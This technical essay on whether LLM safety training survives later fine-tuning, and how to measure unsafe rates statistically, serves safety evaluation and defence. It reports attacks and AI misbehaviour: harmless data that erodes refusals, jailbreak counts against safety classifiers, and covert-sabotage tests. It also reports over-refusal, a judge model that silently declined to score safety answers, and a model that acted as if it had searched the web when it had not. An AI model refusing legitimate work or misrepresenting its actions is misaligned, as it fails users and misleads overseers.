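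Later training can weaken a model's refusals even if harmful examples are filtered out of the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that entirely harmless data can shift the boundary between the requests a model refuses and those it answers. If training makes the model less likely to refuse in general, it can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests that never appeared in the data.

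Researchers fine-tuned three chat models on harmless data chosen to weaken their refusals, then scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On AdvBench, the averages were between 2.1 and 2.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary instructions. A content filter flagged none of the harmless data. One of the models still refused ordinary requests about as rarely as before, so the models hadn't simply lost the ability to refuse.

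Developers may move this boundary deliberately when they train a model to stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful. In and colleagues saw a possible case of this when harmless examples reduced their model's over-refusal but also made it comply with more harmful requests. Any later training meant to make a model less cautious is therefore a good reason to measure its unsafe rate again.

### Why some safety training lasts

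Other experiments have found much more durable behaviour. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept an average of 84% of their safety gains after a second stage of training aimed at helpfulness. The second stage included a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the first stage had the same penalty and changed the models much more.

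The way the later training updates the model probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same 100 examples in two separate runs. The unsafe rate was 75.4% when they updated all the weights and 2.4% when they trained an adapter. Wang and colleagues also trained that Llama model on ordinary Alpaca instructions, and its harm scores on AdvBench stayed close to 1. The two teams used different tests and settings, but the model and the source of the data were nearly the same, so neither the model nor the data source can explain such different results.

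Whether the behaviour survives may also depend on the kind of training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that RL on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning without reducing safety. The gains from Anthropic's constitution documents also lasted through RL, although that RL rewarded harmlessness. RL may change a model's usual behaviour less than imitating someone else's text does, because the model trains on its own outputs.

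The comparisons of wording and size show that the safety data itself has an effect, but the stage at which the model sees it may matter too. In *Safety Mid-Training*, models that saw safety data between pretraining and SFT kept a stable level of safety as the researchers reduced the safety data in SFT, while ordinary base models became less safe. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the effects of safety data in pretraining lasted substantially better than those of safety training added afterwards. Data at these stages is usually plentiful and varied, so moving a few hundred examples earlier may not bring the same benefit.

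After training with an adapter on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the original Qwen had an unsafe rate of 9% and the original Llama 45%. Their developers had trained them on different data with different methods, so it's impossible to tell which difference caused the gap. A developer can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

### A test of durability

The practical answer is to run the later training and see what happens. Published results rarely transfer, partly because researchers seldom test the same things. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Their toolkit offers seven ordinary tasks, which make a good menu:

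| Task | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 5,000 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 5,000 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5,000 |
| Conversation summaries (SAMSum) | 1,000 |
| Database queries | 1,000 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 50,098 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 14,624 |

A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Prepare three versions of the model with the same general training: one with the small safety set, one with a larger set, and a control with neither. Give the two safety sets the same number of weight updates, by repeating the small one if necessary.
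2. Choose three or four later tasks. These should include a general one such as Alpaca, a narrow one such as mathematics, and whatever the product's own customers are most likely to do.
3. Fine-tune a copy of each version on each task, with an adapter and the settings recommended to customers. If customers can update all the weights, repeat the test that way.
4. Measure the unsafe rate, over-refusal and task performance before this training and after 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples.
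5. Calculate the retained share $R$ at each point, and repeat everything with at least one other random seed.

Early measurements matter because safety can collapse within 100 examples of further training. But a test that stops early could underestimate the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that harm rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off as they increased the further training to 10,000 examples.

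The control also prevents us from blaming the safety data for a rise in the unsafe rate that may have little to do with it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied training that makes models less easily swayed by hints in a prompt. After 125 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the trained models seemed to relapse, but the model without this training had become more easily swayed too. Once the researchers subtracted that change, the relapse in the Gemma models was too small to distinguish from chance.

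Suppose the control model's unsafe rate is 60% before the later training and 56% after it. The models trained on the small and large safety sets both start at 4%, then rise to 28% and 14%. The small set's benefit, measured as the gap to the control, falls from 56 points to 28, so it retains $28/56 = 50\%$. The large set retains $42/56 = 75\%$. A test before the later training would have shown no difference between the two sets. With 300 harmful requests, the final 14-point gap is well outside chance. Whether the small set is acceptable still depends on the 28% unsafe rate, because a set can retain most of its benefit and still leave that rate too high.

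If the behaviour learned from the small set wears off faster even with the same number of updates, more varied examples will probably help. If it wears off equally fast with both sets, the developer should check whether the responses share a fixed opening. Zhang and colleagues also made the behaviour last better by keeping 1,000 safety examples and reducing the amount of ordinary data, but the model became less useful.

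### Adding safety examples to the later training

Whoever runs the later training can also mix safety examples into it. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate of maximally harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Both rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

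Adding safety examples to the later data works better for some tasks than others. Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3% of that data and tested the 7B model that had trained on all 7,774 safety examples. Its unsafe rate fell from 32.3% to 21.7% with Alpaca, and from 29.7% to 2.7% with SAMSum. Perhaps a model can easily learn to summarise conversations, as SAMSum teaches, separately from refusing harmful requests, whereas Alpaca teaches it to follow instructions of every kind.

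Choosing examples deliberately, rather than at random, helps when there is room for only a few. Pham and colleagues sorted safety data into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it, and added 50 examples of one type at a time to their Alpaca data. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. With 100 such refusals, or 0.5% of the mix, their best selection method cut the average harm score by 41%, compared with 22% for 100 random safety examples. They also tested two chat models that already had safety training, which is closer to a real repair. Selecting refusals evenly across categories of harm beat random selection there too, but by a smaller margin.

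These refusals could be just as formulaic as the ones that disappear with further training. That matters less in the final stage of training, but anyone who trains the model again will have to repeat the repair.

Developers can also repair the model after further training, as Guo and colleagues did with 10 to 50 examples. They checked that the model kept its general knowledge but did not report over-refusal, which was heavy after Xie and colleagues trained a model on ten examples. A repaired model therefore needs to be retested for over-refusal as well as safety.

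A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can add safety examples to every job and test the result before handing it over. A developer who publishes the weights can only recommend these steps, so a lasting effect from the original safety data matters more for an open model.

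## Checking the grader and putting limits on rare failures

Every unsafe rate depends on a grader, usually another language model, that decides which answers are harmful. A larger test doesn't fix the grader's mistakes. Even with a perfect grader, a test with no failures only shows that failures are probably rarer than some limit, and that limit is often higher than people expect.

### A judge that gave no score

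Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score the Manacá model's answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general chat test with six safety questions. Claude refused to score answers to two of the six, whatever they said. The API returned each refusal as a normal response with a stop code, not as an error, so the average covered only the other four answers. The average was correct for those four, but nothing indicated that two were missing.

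The researchers noticed this while comparing Manacá with other Portuguese models. They then searched the project's eight earlier scoring reports for the same stop code and found the problem in all of them. They now report the number of scored answers next to each average, along with the number of times the judge refused for each model. Every model had lost the same two questions, so the comparison was still fair. But a judge probably refuses the most alarming prompts most often, and those are the most important ones to keep in a safety test.

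Their larger safety test used a simpler grader, a rule that looked for the wording of a refusal. It counted 6 of 218 answers as failures. When the researchers read the six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real failure (the paper doesn't explain the sixth). This lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.5%. However, the audit they describe covered only the apparent failures, so it could only lower the measured rate. An answer that began with a refusal and then helped anyway could have passed the rule and remained undetected among the other 212.

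The choice of judge prompt can also change the measured rate of harmful answers, by up to 24.2 percentage points in an experiment on 400 harmful requests that Menezes and colleagues cite.

### One model, two very different results

Xie and colleagues trained a reasoning model on the full R1-ACT set. It was 98.4% safe on average across three tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in a fourth, BeaverTails. Results for their other models help narrow down the cause.

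| Training data | Unsafe, average of three tests | Harmful, BeaverTails | Over-refusal, XSTest | Answer to harmful requests in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0% | – |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 50% | Written refusal |
| DirectRefusal, 10 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 48% | Written refusal |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 1.6% | 17.1% | 51% | Written refusal |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 1.6% | 40.0% | 19% | Empty |
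| R1-ACT, 10 | 11.6% | 28.8% | 56% | Empty |

BeaverTails may contain more borderline questions, which could explain the gap. The model trained on all of R1-ACT refuses far less than the others, so it might answer more of them. But the model trained on ten R1-ACT examples refused over half of the harmless XSTest prompts and still did badly on BeaverTails. The ten-example DirectRefusal model was about as safe as the ten-example R1-ACT model on the other three tests and did much better on BeaverTails, though it had an advantage because the requests in DirectRefusal came from BeaverTails.

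The grading models also differed. Llama Guard graded the first three tests, and beaver-dam-7b graded BeaverTails. The researchers checked Llama Guard's verdicts by hand for false alarms, and correcting those could only raise the safe rates. They don't describe a similar check for BeaverTails.

The format of the responses may have caused more errors in one grader than in the other. For harmful requests, the reasoning in R1-ACT ends by stating that no further consideration is necessary, and the answer is empty. A model that learned this format gives the grader either nothing to read or only some reasoning about a harmful request, and neither looks like a normal refusal. When Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the R1-ACT data, the answers stayed empty and the BeaverTails rate stayed at 39.9%. Rewriting STAR-1, which has written refusals, cut its rate from 17.1% to 4.8%. But the grader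 can't have counted every empty answer as harmful, or the R1-ACT rate would presumably be far above 40%.

The published results don't show which explanation is right. A developer could find out by running both graders on all 1,663 answers. If beaver-dam-7b also flags a large share of the answers to the first three tests, the grader is the likely cause. If Llama Guard also flags about 40% of the BeaverTails answers as harmful, the prompts are the likely cause. Someone should then read about 100 of the 400 flagged answers and sort them into empty answers, refusals, harmful answers, and empty answers with harmful detail in the reasoning. The last group matters if users can see the reasoning.

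### Checking the grader by hand

A few hundred labels are enough to check most graders:

1. Account for every prompt. The answers that the grader passed, flagged, refused to score or failed to process should add up to the size of the test. Count empty answers separately.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the passed answers.
3. Have two people label both samples against the written definition of harm, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle their disagreements.
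4. Use the labels to correct the measured rate.

Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to agree with a label they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a model to judge whether recommended items were in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form had this weakness. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four points and made the judge look more accurate than it was on individual items.

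If the grader flags a share $f$ of all answers, and people find harm in a share $a$ of the flagged sample and a share $b$ of the passed sample, the corrected unsafe rate is

$$r = f a + (1-f)\,b.$$

Suppose a test has 2,000 answers and the grader flags 160, or 8%. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find 60 harmful, then read 200 of the passed answers and find 2 harmful. The corrected harmful rate is $0.08 \times 0.6 + 0.92 \times 0.01$, or 5.7%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed answers. Two out of 200 has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.3% to 3.6%, so the grader could have missed between 5 and 66 harmful answers in the whole test.

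Labelling 300 answers for every version of a model takes time, so a developer may want to reuse what the labels revealed about the grader. Let $t$ be the share of harmful answers that it flags and $e$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$r = \frac{f-e}{t-e}.$$

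In the example, $t$ is about 84% and $e$ about 3.4%. If the grader flags 5% of the next version's answers, the corrected rate is 2.0%. If it flags 3%, the formula gives −0.5%, which is impossible. False alarms alone could account for all the flags, so the test can't show whether the model has any failures. In one of its datasets, the catalogue study had only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when $t$ and $e$ are close together.

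Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertain the corrected rate is. For a test of $n$ answers and a labelled sample with $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful answers, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{e(1-e)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_1}}{(t-e)^2}.$$

When failures are rare, $r^2$ is tiny and $(1-r)^2$ is close to 1, so the number of labelled harmless answers matters most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten harmless and ten harmful answers, then using the grader's estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

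Reusing $t$ and $e$ assumes that the grader makes the same errors on the new model's answers. This is risky when the safety data has changed, because that often changes how the model refuses. A grader that handled written refusals well might fail on R1-ACT's empty answers. The developer should therefore label a new sample whenever the grader, its prompt or the style of the responses changes.

### What a clean test allows

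Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of requests. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
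|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A popular product could receive a million requests of one kind within days, so 3,000 clean tests are reassuring only if a thousand failures among those requests would be acceptable.

With very few tests, the Wilson interval works better. When there are no failures, its upper end is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which for 20 runs is $3.84/23.84$, or about 16%. In the simulations of workplace agents by Lynch and colleagues, ten models together had no covert sabotage in 200 runs. Pooling the runs gives an upper limit of 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten models. Any one of them could still have a rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues also note that their intervals don't account for errors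 by the judge.

Those errors raise the limit. If the grader catches only a share $t$ of failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/(tn)$ after $n$ tests with no detected failures. If $t$ is 84%, as in the earlier example, the limit after 3,000 tests is 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

Tests that resemble each other raise it much more. Many safety tests take a few base requests and paraphrase or translate each one many times. With $m$ versions of each request, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two versions of the same request, $n$ tests are worth roughly

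$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 3,000 prompts are 30 versions each of 100 requests and $\rho$ is 0.5, the test is worth about 194 independent prompts. The limit is then about 1.5%, or 15 times what the number of prompts suggests. A clean result gives no estimate of $\rho$, so the number of base requests is the safer figure to use for $n$.

### Counting successful attacks

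The same caution applies to the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, where Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities per query. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at a constant rate, a Poisson calculation would give these intervals.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
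| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap, but the true rates could still differ, so it helps to compare the first and last systems directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the last system received 22% of their combined queries. If both had the same true rate, the last system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The newer system may well be more robust, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

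Even these intervals are too narrow, because attackers' queries aren't independent samples. An attacker sees what the system blocked and adapts the next attempt. They may send hundreds of failed queries while developing a single attack, and once it works, they can reuse it many times. A rate of five per million therefore doesn't mean each query has a five-in-a-million chance of success. Success also depends on who takes part and how long they persist. For example, the only serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

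The rate also depends on how the researchers counted queries. They included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This rule could also exclude someone who found a way past the classifiers early and rarely triggered a refusal.

Counting attackers or hours of work would come closer to what a developer wants to know. For the final system, one vulnerability in 1,736 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours. That range still assumes future attackers will resemble the people in the programme.

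### Forecasting the worst prompts

A count of failures does not show which passes were close calls. For example, a model might refuse one request every time but give a harmful answer to another once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these close calls to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss.

For each prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces the harmful behaviour, then convert it into a score:

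$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities, which makes the pattern among the riskiest prompts easier to see. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The theory of extreme values suggests that for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a line,

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ future prompts, the riskiest should score about as high as the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast,

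$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_{\max}(n) \approx e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.75.

| Number of prompts | $-\log p$ for the riskiest | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
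|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures. Yet according to the forecast, someone among a million users may find a prompt that produces a harmful answer about one time in 18. Prompts that rarely fail can also pose a high risk together. If prompt $i$ produces a harmful answer with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which can be high even when every $p_i$ is small.

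Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 prompts from 900. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

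Those results mostly concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time when the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the probabilities with less.

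The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast of the worst of 2,050 prompts, based on 250, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

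The prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance by giving a language model the same instruction, so a small sample probably represented the rest well. Real users' prompts are much more varied. If a dangerous kind of prompt occurs once in 5,000, a sample of 250 will usually contain none, and the line will reflect only the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum note that no forecasting method can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. A low forecast is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though a high one is still a good reason to delay a release.

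### Failures outside the sample

All these limits and forecasts apply to requests like those in the test. Suppose a share $w$ of real requests come from situations that the test never sampled, and the limit for the sampled situations is $L$. The overall failure rate can then be as high as

$$(1-w)L + w,$$

because the model could fail every time in the other situations. With 3,000 clean tests and $w$ at 1%, the limit is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Another 100,000 tests of the same kind would hardly change it. New tools, new users and new attacks also change $w$ after release.

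Real conversations can reduce $w$. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then measure how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

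When the true rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard test of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but it did better on the behaviours that changed most.

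The largest prediction error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Realistic prompts therefore aren't enough if the tools behave differently in the test.

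The sample also left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from business customers and the API. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

A small team without its own traffic can start with WildChat, a public set of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Forecasts from it were less accurate, but most were within a factor of three of the real rates on average.

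### Signals after release

Once the model has real users, the developer can look for failures in situations that nobody tested. No single signal is enough, because each one misses some kinds of failure.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-release grader's results on a random sample of conversations | Known failures that are more common than forecast | Failures that the grader doesn't recognise |
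| An open-ended audit of a random sample | New kinds of failure | Very rare failures |
| The share of traffic in situations missing from the tests | New languages, formats or tools, before any harm occurs | Whether the model fails there |
| The highest estimated risk among recent prompts | Prompts that are getting close to causing a known failure | Behaviour that nobody is measuring |
| Reports from users and outside researchers | Harm that someone notices | Successful misuse, which the user has no reason to report |

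By the rule of three, a team has to examine about $3/p$ randomly sampled conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure with rate $p$. At 10,000 conversations a week, that takes about 30 weeks for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The team can find failures faster by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, such as those where a safety classifier came close to blocking an answer or where the model refused in writing but still used a tool. It still needs a random sample as well, because the suspicious sample contains only the kinds of conversation the team already knows to suspect.

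A change in one week's rate may mean little. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. For the estimated risk of individual prompts, Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as new prompts arrive, so that it depends less on a test set that may be out of date.

When any of these signals reveals a failure, the team should run its grader on that conversation before writing new training data. If the grader passes the conversation, the measured rates for that kind of failure have probably been too low.
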